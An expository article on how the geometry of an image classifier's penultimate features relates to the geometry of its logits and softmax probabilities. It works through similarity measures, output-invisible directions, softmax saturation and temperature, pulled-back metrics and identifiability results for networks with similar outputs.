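# Feature geometry and output geometry in image classifiers: whether they agree, and what disagreement means for interpretation

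## Features, logits and probabilities, and how their geometry is compared

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "leopard" or "lorry". Most classifiers since the 2010s have been neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer is a simple numerical operation with weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network labels a large set of example pictures well. Between the picture and the label, the network computes several intermediate descriptions of the picture. Each description is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Two pictures whose points are close together at one layer may be farther apart at the next.

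Feature geometry is the pattern of distances or similarities just before the layer that scores the classes. Output geometry is the corresponding pattern in the network's class scores or probabilities. Researchers often study a network's features to understand it, but its users see only its outputs. How far conclusions about the features apply to the outputs depends on whether the two geometries agree.

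### From one image to a set of probabilities

A convenient example is ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that Microsoft researchers published in 2015, applied to ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. A photograph usually enters ResNet-50 as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The layers reduce it to a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Averaging over the 49 positions gives a single vector of 2,048 numbers, the penultimate features h.

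The last linear layer, or readout, turns h into one score per class:

z = Wh + b

Here W is a matrix of weights with 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns, and b (the bias) is a vector of 1,000 constants. Each class has its own row of W, so the score of class k is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

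p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With only three classes, leopard, jaguar and lorry, logits of (5, 3, 0) become probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006.

"Output" can therefore mean the logits or the probabilities. The choice matters because the softmax removes some differences between logit vectors and shrinks others at high confidence. Names on the feature side vary too. Some papers call the logits the "penultimate layer". *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* (Wald, Ulrich and colleagues, 2024) uses the "last hidden layer", which can still hold a separate vector for each grid position. Two photographs of the same blender in different corners of the frame may then look dissimilar when compared position by position, but averaging over the grid largely removes this mismatch.

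### Geometry as a table, and the measures that fill it

A similarity matrix describes the geometry of N images in any of these spaces. It has N rows and N columns, and its entry (i, j) gives the similarity between the network's responses to images i and j. Its size depends on the number of images and not on the length of the vectors, so we can compare the matrix for 2,048 features entry by entry with the matrix for 1,000 logits, even though we can't subtract one vector from the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) bases its comparison of networks on these matrices, which neuroscientists had used earlier to compare brain recordings.

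Four of the measures below compare two vectors and can fill such a table. The fifth, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two finished tables.

| Measure | Formula | Reading | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) | How nearly two vectors point the same way, from −1 to 1 | The length of either vector; a rotation or reflection of the whole space |
| Euclidean distance | ‖u − v‖ = √Σ(u_k − v_k)² | The straight-line distance between two points | A rotation or reflection of the whole space; the same shift of all points |
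| KL divergence | KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k) | How poorly q stands in for p; 0 only when they are equal | The same reordering of the classes in p and q |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2 | How far two distributions lie from their average, from 0 to log 2 | The same reordering of the classes; the order of p and q |
| CKA (linear version) | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | How well two similarity matrices match, from 0 to 1 | A rotation, reflection, shift or uniform rescaling of either space |

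KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) apply only to probabilities. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With natural logarithms, the divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.37, and the reverse is 0.51. JSD is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.693. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't change either divergence.

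A claim that two images "have similar outputs" should specify the space and the measure, because the same pair can be close under one measure and far apart under another. Suppose a second image has logits (10, 6, 0), twice those of the leopard above. The cosine similarity of the two logit vectors is exactly 1, but their Euclidean distance is 5.8, as large as the length of the leopard's vector. The second image's probabilities are about 0.982, 0.018 and nearly 0, and the JSD between the two distributions is 0.024, close to its minimum of 0.

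ResNet-50's features are averages of non-negative numbers, so the cosine similarity of any two raw feature vectors lies between 0 and 1. Wald and colleagues subtract the average feature vector before they compare images. This can change which images are neighbours, because shifting all the vectors changes the cosines between them.

In the CKA formula, X and Y have one row per image, for instance features in X and logits in Y, with each column's mean subtracted. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The centred similarity matrices are XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and the CKA score is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their norms. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes this score as the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. X and Y must cover the same images, but their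 vectors may have different numbers of entries, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out. A corrected estimator matters most when a test uses fewer images than features, which happens easily with 2,048 features, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023).

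CKA is sensitive to some changes that a readout could easily undo. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling of features, duplicated features and redundant features as examples. If one of two uncorrelated features with equal variance is duplicated, the CKA between the old and new feature sets is 3/√10, or about 0.95, although a readout that splits the weight between the two copies would produce the same logits as before.

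Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore such changes. One argument for ignoring every invertible linear change is that the next linear layer can always reverse it. Kornblith and colleagues reply that a measure with this property is uninformative when there are at least as many features as images. For example, with 1,000 images and 2,048 features, any two sets of features in which the 1,000 vectors are linearly independent receive the same score. They add that gradient descent training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, so scale carries information about the network. A measure that ignores all invertible linear changes will often show agreement between two networks where CKA or Euclidean distance shows a difference.

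### Agreement between images, between classes and between models

People often conflate three questions when they ask whether features and outputs "agree". At the image level, the question is whether two images with similar features in a given network also get similar outputs from it. At the class level, it is whether the classes whose features lie close together are the ones the network confuses. At the model level, it is whether two networks that give similar outputs also have similar features.

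Wald and colleagues test agreement directly at the image level. They take 2,000 ImageNet test images, compute the feature similarity and the JSD of the softmax probabilities for each pair of images, and correlate the two measures across pairs. Because JSD grows with dissimilarity, agreement would appear as a strongly negative correlation.

A miniature classifier shows how agreement can fail. It has two features, h₁ and h₂, and two classes, with logits z_cat = 4h₁ − 8 and z_dog = 8 − 4h₁. The second feature does not enter the logits at all, so moving along it is an output-invisible direction. Three images have these features:

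- Image A: (2.5, 2), probability of "cat" 0.98
- Image B: (2.5, 6), probability of "cat" 0.98
- Image C: (1.5, 2), probability of "cat" 0.02

C is A's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance, at a distance of 1, while B is 4 away. Cosine similarity gives the same order, with 0.97 for A and C and 0.88 for A and B. The order reverses for softmax probabilities, where the JSD is 0 between A and B and 0.60 between A and C, out of a maximum of 0.69.

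At the class level, the objects in the table are classes. A common choice is to average the features of all images in each class and compare the averages. On the output side, a confusion table records how often the network labels images of one class as another, or how much probability it gives the other class on average. Confusion also depends on how widely each class spreads around its average, so a pair of classes with closer averages can be confused less often. Suppose leopards and jaguars sit one unit apart in feature space along the direction that separates them, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, while huskies and wolves sit four units apart, each with a standard deviation of 3. If the values follow a bell curve and the readout draws each boundary halfway, the network almost never confuses leopards with jaguars, but it mistakes about a quarter of huskies for wolves and a quarter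 of wolves for huskies.

An image-level result would hardly reveal this. If each of the 1,000 classes supplies two of the 2,000 images, the correlation covers 1,999,000 pairs, and only four of them contain a leopard and a jaguar. Class-level agreement does not settle the image-level question either. The class averages may match the confusion table perfectly while the images within each class differ in features along directions unrelated to their differences in output.

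Klabunde and colleagues distinguish two kinds of similarity between models. Representational similarity is how alike two networks' internal features are on the same inputs, apart from any differences the chosen measure ignores. Functional similarity is how alike their outputs are. The simplest functional measure is the difference in accuracy, but it is coarse, because two networks that each misclassify 20 percent of images may give the same label to every image or different labels to as many as 40 percent. Disagreement is the share of images on which their top classes differ. Averaging the JSD between their outputs over images also takes confidence into account. Wald and colleagues use the same formula to compare two images in one network, while here it compares two networks on the same image.

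Suppose a second network is identical to the miniature classifier except that its h₂ is an eighth as large. Every logit and probability is the same, so functional similarity is perfect. Image A now has features (2.5, 0.25) and image B has (2.5, 0.75), which puts them half a unit apart. C is still one unit from A, so A's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance is now B. The answer to the image-level question for A is therefore opposite in the two networks, even though their outputs are identical.

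Replacing the features h with Qh and the weights W with WQ⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, leaves the logits unchanged because WQ⁻¹Qh = Wh. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use this as the starting intuition for their analysis of two-layer linear networks. If Q is a rotation, the inner products between the features of different images also stay the same, but other choices of Q generally change them.

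Features can also match while outputs differ. Two networks may share every layer up to h but have readouts with opposite signs. CKA between their features is then 1, yet in a two-class problem they predict opposite classes for every image whose logits are not exactly tied. Klabunde and colleagues allow for this case when they state that networks with different outputs must have different features at some layer, unless the final layer explains the difference. This exception is important for penultimate features because only the final layer separates them from the logits.

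Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, conclude that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. This does not contradict the point above, because they define functional similarity differently. They call two sets of features functionally similar when both contain the same information about the label, so that an ideal readout could predict equally well from either, whatever readouts the networks actually have. By that definition, the two networks with opposite signs are functionally similar. From here on, functional similarity always means a direct comparison of outputs.

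CKA is poorly suited to that direct comparison. If one network labels every cat "cat" and every dog "dog", and another swaps the two labels, their outputs have identical similarity matrices, so the CKA between them is 1. Klabunde and colleagues therefore advise against measures that ignore column order when each column represents a fixed class. Within a single network, CKA between features and logits is still useful because it measures whether the same images lie near one another in both spaces.

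### Which space an interpretation reads

Anyone who wants to explain what a trained network does has to choose a space, and often does so without much discussion. Nearest-neighbour explanations show the stored images whose features are closest to those of a new image, to suggest what the new image resembles to the network. Image search works the same way, and Wald and colleagues also use retrieval to test feature similarity, finding the closest match among 5,000 other images for each of 2,000 query images. For image A in the first miniature network, a nearest-neighbour explanation by Euclidean distance would show C, which the network classifies as a dog with 98 percent probability. A viewer would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network's prediction for A was uncertain.

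Similarity maps can be misread in the same way, on a larger scale. They show a similarity matrix in two dimensions, placing images or classes with similar features close together. The network does not necessarily confuse neighbouring classes, though a reader may assume it does.

Probes are small classifiers, usually linear, trained on h to predict a property of the image, such as whether the background is grass. A successful linear probe shows that the property can be predicted linearly from the features, but not that the readout uses it. If h₂ in the miniature network measured grass, a probe could recover it perfectly even though no class probability depended on it.

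In an audit of behaviour, the auditor feeds in images and records labels, error rates for different groups of images, or confidence. Most functional measures need no access to the inside of the network. If two networks give similar results, the similarity is established only for the images used. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks may look alike because the inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences. Even an audit of every possible image could not distinguish the two miniature networks, although a nearest-neighbour explanation of image A would show a dog in one and a cat in the other.

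## What the last layer and the softmax keep and discard

In the miniature classifier, the second feature had a weight of zero, so it could not affect the outputs. A readout can also discard information when none of its weights is zero. Suppose two classes have logits 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + 2h₂. Raising both features by 1 raises both logits by 3, so the probabilities stay the same. The output-invisible direction combines two features, each of which affects the probabilities when it changes alone.

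Distances between images can change in three ways as features become probabilities. The readout stretches some directions, shrinks others and may erase some. The softmax then discards any constant added to all the logits, and it compresses the differences between confident predictions. A new classifier with three features and two classes shows all three changes if its logits are the first two features, z = (h₁, h₂). The table compares four pairs of images, using Euclidean distances for features and logits.

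| Pair | Features | Feature distance | Logit distance | Probability of class 1 | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (4, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0.982 and 0.982 | 0 |
| A and C | (4, 0, 0) and (9, 5, 0) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0.982 and 0.982 | 0 |
| A and D | (4, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.982 and 0.998 | 0.003 |
| E and F | (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.622 and 0.378 | 0.030 |

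A and C are the least similar pair by logit distance, but by JSD they are as similar as two images can be. E and F have the closest features of any pair, but they are the farthest apart by JSD.

### How the readout changes distances

The bias b is the same for every image, so subtracting one logit vector from another cancels it. For two images with features h and h′, the squared logit distance is

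‖z − z′‖² = (h − h′)ᵀ WᵀW (h − h′)

Without the matrix WᵀW in the middle, this would be the squared feature distance. Logit distances are proportional to feature distances for every possible pair only if WᵀW is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the readout stretches all directions by the same factor.

The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches feature space along a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose W has a strong direction with a singular value of 5 and a weak one with a singular value of 0.05. Two images one unit apart along the strong direction have logits 5 apart, while two images ten units apart along the weak direction have logits only 0.5 apart.

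A direction's effect on logit distances depends on its singular value multiplied by the spread of real images along it, so a small singular value does not by itself make a direction unimportant. For example, multiplying a feature by 100 and dividing its weights by 100 changes the singular values but not the logits. Braun, Grant and Saxe start from the same kind of exchange.

The readout erases any direction whose singular value is zero. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits each feature vector into a part that affects the readout's output and a part in the null space, the set of directions that W maps to zero. Images A and B differ only in the null-space part, and real images can differ there too. *ViM* describes an earlier demonstration in which researchers altered an image heavily but changed its features only within the null space. The altered image resembled none of the training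 images, yet the network still classified it with high confidence.

### The constant that the softmax ignores

Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(c) cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. C's logits, (9, 5), are A's logits, (4, 0), plus 5, so A and C have the same probabilities. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and K logits have K − 1 independent differences.

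In a classifier with K classes and D features, at most K − 1 dimensions of feature space can affect the probabilities, so at least D − (K − 1) dimensions cannot.

| Classifier | Features | Classes | Output-invisible dimensions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,049 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 503 |
| 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 64 | 10 | 55 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 768 | 1,000 | 0 |

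CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. If the 1,000 rows of ResNet-50's W are linearly independent, moving the features along 1,048 of the 1,049 output-invisible dimensions leaves the logits unchanged. Moving them along the remaining dimension changes all 1,000 logits by the same amount.

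So at least 51 percent of ResNet-50's dimensions, and 98 percent of the ResNet-18's, have no influence on the probabilities. The share of the variation among images that has no influence may be different, because these percentages come from the shape of W alone, and the features of real images may vary widely along those dimensions or hardly at all. They would hardly vary there under complete neural collapse, the late-training pattern in which the features of each class converge to one point. ResNet features also cannot be negative, which rules out any movement that would lower a feature already at zero.

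Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, considered it sensible to assume that a classifier has more features than classes, as his 20-layer ResNet does. ViT-B/16 does not have more features than classes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that its readout can have full column rank, in which case different feature vectors always produce different logits. The probabilities also differ, unless the vectors differ along a direction that changes every logit equally. ViT-B/16 need not erase any feature direction, but its readout can still have very small singular values, and large feature differences along the corresponding directions change the logits only slightly.

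Many applications keep only one number from the probabilities, the confidence in the top class, and this number has a blind spot of its own. Its gradient with respect to the features is

p_c (w_c − Σ_k p_k w_k)

where c is the top class and w_k is the row of W for class k. A small step at right angles to this gradient leaves the confidence unchanged to first order. For ViT-B/16 that means 767 of the 768 dimensions, as Shin and Kim calculate, even when the readout itself erases nothing. The blindness is local because the gradient points in a different direction for different images. It also concerns the top probability alone. Moving from probabilities of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) leaves the confidence at 0.80, while a comparison of the full distributions would register the change.

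The constant that the softmax ignores can carry information about the image. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs from the logits of a ResNet-152, then added constants to the logits. They tested a standard version of the network and one trained adversarially, which makes a network more resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. For the adversarially trained version, constants between −0.3 and 0.3 mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions. The effect was weaker in the standard version.

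A generator's reconstructions are indirect evidence because they depend on what the generator has learned as well as on the logits. Teterwak and colleagues therefore also changed the brightness of the photographs and fitted the constant that best accounted for the resulting change in logits. The constant rose steadily with brightness in the adversarially trained network, but rose and then fell in the standard one. Training does not directly reward a network for encoding brightness in this constant, since the training loss depends only on the probabilities. The finding dates from 2021 and concerns one architecture, but it shows that two photographs can differ in their logits for reasons unrelated to the classification.

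Subtracting each image's mean logit first makes logit distances reflect the probabilities. A and C then both have centred logits of (2, −2). CKA centres each logit across images, so it does not remove a brightness-related constant that varies from image to image.

The constant that the softmax discards is different from the norm of the logit vector. *ViM* describes the softmax as discarding the norm, which is only loosely true. Doubling the leopard's logits in the earlier example changed the probabilities, while adding 5 to both of A's logits raises their norm from 4 to 10.3 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

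### Saturation and temperature

The logits of A and D are almost three times as far apart as those of E and F, yet the probability of class 1 differs by only 0.016 between A and D, compared with 0.245 between E and F. The derivatives of the softmax explain why. If logit k rises slightly, p_k rises by p_k(1 − p_k) times as much, and every other probability p_j falls by p_j p_k times as much. In matrix form, these derivatives are

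diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When one probability is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, every entry of the matrix is close to 0, and small logit changes barely alter the probabilities.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the probability vector never moves more than half as far as the logit vector, and that ½ is the smallest limit that holds everywhere. Many earlier papers had assumed a limit of 1, and one had claimed ¼. The ratio of the two distances approaches ½ when two classes are tied and the others have negligible probability.

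The proof sums the absolute values in each row of the derivative matrix, which gives 2p_k(1 − p_k) for row k. When the top probability p is at least one half, the largest sum is 2p(1 − p). For small changes, the probabilities move at most this fraction of the distance the logits move. The fraction is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.18 at p = 0.9, 0.035 at A's probability of 0.982 and 0.005 at D's probability of 0.998.

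Nair also added small random changes to ResNet-50's logits for 25,000 images and found that the ratio stayed well below ½, the theorem's upper bound. A random change to 1,000 logits rarely lines up with the difference between the two leading classes, so the low ratios do not show how sensitive the probabilities are to meaningful changes.

Saturation compresses differences but does not erase them. The logarithm of p_k is z_k minus a constant shared by all classes, so log-probabilities recover the logits up to that constant. The main practical limit is rounding. In single-precision arithmetic, the top probability becomes exactly 1 once its logit leads all the others by about 17, although the small probabilities may still be distinguishable. Comparing log-probabilities avoids saturation but gives rare outcomes great weight, so a fall from 0.000001 to 0.000000001 counts as much as a fall from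 0.5 to 0.0005.

Another remedy is to divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 4, the probability of class 1 is 0.731 for A and 0.818 for D, so the gap between them grows from 0.016 to 0.087. The gap between E and F shrinks from 0.245 to 0.062. A and D are now farther apart in probabilities than E and F, although no logit, feature or predicted class has changed. A and C have equal probabilities at every temperature.

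In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* that minimising the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs amounts to matching logits as the temperature becomes very high, and to matching labels as it approaches zero. A review, *Knowledge Distillation in Vision Transformers* (2023), derives the high-temperature result from the approximation exp(z/T) ≈ 1 + z/T, assuming that each network's logits average to zero. This assumption removes the constant that the softmax ignores.

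The same algebra applies to two images in one network. When the logit differences are small compared with T,

KL(p‖p′) ≈ ‖z̃ − z̃′‖² / (2KT²)

where z̃ and z̃′ are the logits after subtracting each image's mean. At the opposite extreme, as T approaches zero, A and D both receive a probability of 1 for class 1 and become identical, while E and F receive opposite labels and reach the maximum JSD of 0.693. The choice of temperature therefore sets the geometry of the probabilities somewhere between a comparison of labels and a comparison of centred logits. A statement that two images have similar probabilities is hard to interpret without it.

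### A distance on features that follows the probabilities

We can define a distance on the features by how much the output probabilities change, instead of comparing two geometries. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that two internal vectors should count as close when they lead to similar output distributions. They work out what this implies for any model whose output is a softmax of linear scores, such as an image classifier.

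Their starting point is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax, here written as

L(h) = log Σ_k exp(w_k·h + b_k)

The log-probability of class k is then w_k·h + b_k − L(h). Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(p‖p′) = L(h′) − L(h) − ∇L(h)·(h′ − h)

where the gradient ∇L(h) = Σ_k p_k w_k is the average of the class weight vectors, weighted by their probabilities. L is a convex function, meaning that its graph never falls below any of its tangent planes. The right-hand side is the height of the graph at h′ above the plane that touches it at h. Mathematicians call such a gap a Bregman divergence.

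Moving from A to D raises L from 4.018 to 6.002. The tangent plane at A gives 5.982 at D, and the gap of 0.020 is the KL divergence of A's distribution from D's. The divergence in the other direction is 0.011, because the tangent plane at D has a different slope. Between E and F it is 0.122 in both directions. The KL divergence between A and B is zero because they differ only in the third feature, which does not affect L.

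For a small step δ in feature space, the gap depends only on the curvature of L:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W δ

The matrix Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W is the pulled-back metric. It measures a small change in the features by how much that change, passed through the readout, alters the probabilities. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the construction to earlier layers by multiplying in the derivatives of the layers in between.

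The expression is easier to understand as a variance. Let d = Wδ be the change in the logits. Apart from the factor ½, the cost of the step is

Σ_k p_k d_k² − (Σ_k p_k d_k)²

This is the variance of the logit change d_k when class k is drawn according to the current probabilities. The variance is zero if the last layer maps the step to zero, because every d_k is then zero, or if the step raises all logits equally, because the d_k are then equal. The variance is small if one class has nearly all the probability, because almost every draw gives that class.

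If the top class has probability 1 − ε and no logit changes by more than R relative to the top logit, the variance is at most εR². Halving ε, the probability left for the other classes, halves this bound even if the logits change as much as before.

With two classes, the approximate KL divergence is ½p(1 − p)m², where m is the change in the difference between the logits. For E and F, this gives 0.117, close to the exact value of 0.122. For A and D, it gives 0.035, far above the exact 0.020, because the softmax becomes flatter from A to D and the approximation uses only the flatness at A. For a step a tenth as long, from A to (4.2, 0, 0), the approximation is within about 7 percent of the exact value. The pulled-back metric is therefore reliable for small changes around an image, but comparing images that are far apart requires the full divergence.

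Park and colleagues point out that the matrix is effectively low-rank when the softmax concentrates on a few outcomes. Suppose a classifier gives leopard a probability of 0.6, jaguar 0.4 and lorry one in a million. The metric then measures little except movement along the difference between the leopard and jaguar weight vectors. A small step that changes only the lorry logit has almost no length under this metric, however large lorry's weights are. For an image halfway between a leopard and a lorry, the same step could be among the longest. No fixed reweighting of the features can reproduce this, because the weight of each direction depends on the image.

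The dependence on position also means that the halfway point between two feature vectors may not have probabilities halfway between theirs. Suppose two images have logits of (8, 0, 6) and (0, 8, 6). The first two classes each have a probability of 0.88 in one image and almost 0 in the other, and the third class has 0.12 in both. Averaging the features averages the logits to (4, 4, 6), which raises the third class's probability to 0.79. Park and colleagues observed this pattern in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. A picture of a black-and-white dog had a much higher probability halfway between the vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end.

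Both of these 2026 papers developed the geometry for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal vectors. *FishBack* tested the geometry only on language models, but the algebra for the last layer applies unchanged to image classifiers. How uneven the pulled-back metric is in a trained image classifier depends on that classifier's weights and confidence, so it has to be measured.

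### What the features guarantee about the outputs

Within one network, two images with equal features always have equal logits and equal probabilities, since everything after h is a fixed function of h. There is also a version for features that are merely close. Yousefzadeh uses the fact that the logit distance between two images is at most their feature distance multiplied by the largest singular value of W. Combining this with Nair's limit gives

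‖p − p′‖ ≤ ½ σ_max(W) ‖h − h′‖

where σ_max(W) is that largest singular value. In the example it is 1. The probability vectors of E and F are 0.346 apart, just under the limit of 0.354. Those of A and D are 0.022 apart, and the limit is 1. The bound excludes unexpectedly large changes in the probabilities but says little about how small the changes will be.

It also applies only to Euclidean distance. The features of E, (0.5, 0, 0), have a cosine similarity of 1 with those of A, but the probability of class 1 is 0.622 for E and 0.982 for A. A search that ranks images by cosine similarity can therefore return a perfect match whose predicted class has a much lower probability than the query's.

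An image's distance from the nearest class boundary gives a related guarantee about its predicted label. In feature space, the boundary between two classes is the flat surface where their logits are equal. The distance from an image to the boundary between its predicted class i and another class j is (z_i − z_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖. If r is the smallest of these distances, every feature vector less than r away receives the same label. For A, r is 2.83, and for E it is 0.35. Yousefzadeh calculates the distance with the added condition that features cannot be negative, which can increase the distance but never reduce it. B is 3 units from A, just outside the guaranteed radius, but has the same label because changing the third feature does not move an image toward the boundary.

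None of these guarantees works in reverse. With more than K − 1 features, different feature vectors can have exactly the same probabilities. With a full-column-rank readout, as ViT-B/16 may have, equal probabilities can imply equal features, but features can still be far apart when their probabilities are nearly equal. In the two-class example, logits of (20, 0) and (40, 0) give probabilities that differ by about two billionths, while the feature vectors are 20 units apart even if their third coordinates are equal.

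A class-level comparison can give different results depending on whether the averaging comes before or after the softmax. The readout is linear, so it maps a class's average features exactly to its average logits, but the softmax generally doesn't map average logits to average probabilities. For example, if one image has logits of (8, 0) and another (0, 0), their average logits of (4, 0) give a probability of 0.98 for class 1, while the average of their two probabilities is 0.75.

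## Proofs about models with similar outputs and different features

The guarantees so far compare two images in one network. Comparing two networks is harder because each has its own feature space. A readout can undo any invertible linear change to its features, so identical outputs can determine the features at best up to an invertible linear map. Under certain conditions, they do determine the features up to such a map. The guarantee is weaker when the outputs are only similar, and how much weaker depends on how similarity is measured.

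### When identical probabilities determine the features

Several groups proved versions of this result, called linear identifiability, between 2020 and 2023. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a combined proof for models whose output is a softmax of linear scores with no bias. The logit of class k is w_k·h, where w_k is the class's weight vector and h is the image's feature vector. Suppose two such networks with D features each assign the same probability to every class for every image. If one of them satisfies a diversity condition, there is an invertible matrix A such that h(x) = Ah′(x) for every image x.

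The diversity condition has two parts:

- There are D images whose feature vectors are linearly independent after we subtract the features of a reference image.
- There are D classes whose weight vectors are linearly independent after we subtract the weight vector of a reference class.

The proof starts from the ratio of two probabilities. The denominator of the softmax cancels, which leaves

log(p_k / p_0) = (w_k − w_0)·h

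where class 0 is the reference class. If the two networks have equal probabilities, they also have equal log-ratios. We can place D independent weight differences from the first network in the columns of a square matrix L, and the corresponding differences from the second network in L′. Then Lᵀh(x) = L′ᵀh′(x) for every image. Because L is invertible, h(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀh′(x), and the product of the two matrices is A. The condition on the images ensures that A is invertible as well. If the networks have biases, the same steps give a linear map plus a constant shift.

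For example, suppose a network has two features and class weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If an image has probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the log-ratios of the first two probabilities to the third are 2 and 1, so the image's features must be (2, 1). A second network with the same probabilities but different weights would have different features, and a single matrix would convert one network's features into the other's for every image.

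Two features required three classes here. In general, the diversity condition requires at least one more class than features, because one class serves as the reference. The usual ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet have more features than classes, so neither can meet the condition, whatever their weights are. Two ResNet-18s that give identical probabilities to the ten classes must agree, up to a linear map, on the nine or fewer dimensions that affect those probabilities. The feature directions that don't affect the probabilities could contain unrelated information about the images in each model.

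ViT-B/16 has more classes than features, so it can satisfy the diversity condition. Language models usually have many more possible outputs than features, and Nielsen and colleagues expect them to satisfy the condition more often than standard image classifiers do. They also cite an extension of the theorem that covers models without diversity but guarantees a weaker relation than an invertible linear map.

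### Nearly equal probabilities and rearranged classes

Separately trained networks almost never output exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence between two networks' probabilities, averaged over images, does not guarantee that a linear map nearly relates their features. They constructed pairs of networks with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and features that no linear map can match.

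A version with two features and four classes shows how the construction works. In the first network, the weight vectors of cat, dog, lorry and ship point east, north, west and south, and all have length ρ. Each class's features cluster around the direction of its weight vector. The second network swaps the weight vectors of lorry and ship and rotates their feature clusters to match, so that each image keeps its distance from the origin and its angle to its own class's weight vector. The cat and dog clusters don't move.

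No linear map can turn the first arrangement into the second. A linear map that leaves the east and north clusters in place must leave every point in place, so it cannot swap the other two. This is still impossible if the map also adds a constant shift.

However, the probabilities converge as ρ grows and the features stay fixed. For a cat image with features of length 1 pointing 20 degrees north of east, the ship logit exceeds the lorry logit in the first network, and the order is reversed in the second.

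| Length ρ | Change in the ship and lorry logits between networks | Probability of ship in the first network | KL divergence for this image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.79 each | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| 18 | 10.76 each | about 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻⁹ |

KL divergence multiplies each class's log-ratio by the class's probability. The log-ratios grow in proportion to ρ, but the probabilities of the wrong classes shrink exponentially, so the products go to zero. The top class's term also goes to zero, because both networks give that class a probability approaching 1.

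Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more thoroughly rearranged pair. They measured feature similarity with the mean canonical correlation, which averages the correlations between paired directions, one from each network's feature space. The first pair is the one along which the two networks' features correlate most strongly, and each later pair is the most strongly correlated among directions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean is 1 when an invertible linear map relates the features exactly. In the four-class example, with clusters of equal size shrunk to single points, it is 0.5, because the features correlate perfectly along the diagonal that separates cats and dogs from lorries and ships, and not at all along the other diagonal.

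| Length of the weight vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeds 0.001. The last column shows a different distance between the networks' probabilities, which does reflect the rearrangement.

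As a corollary, if every image has a single correct label, both networks in such a pair can bring cross-entropy, the usual training loss, as close to zero as we like. This loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the ranking of the wrong classes does not affect it. The corollary shows that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them.

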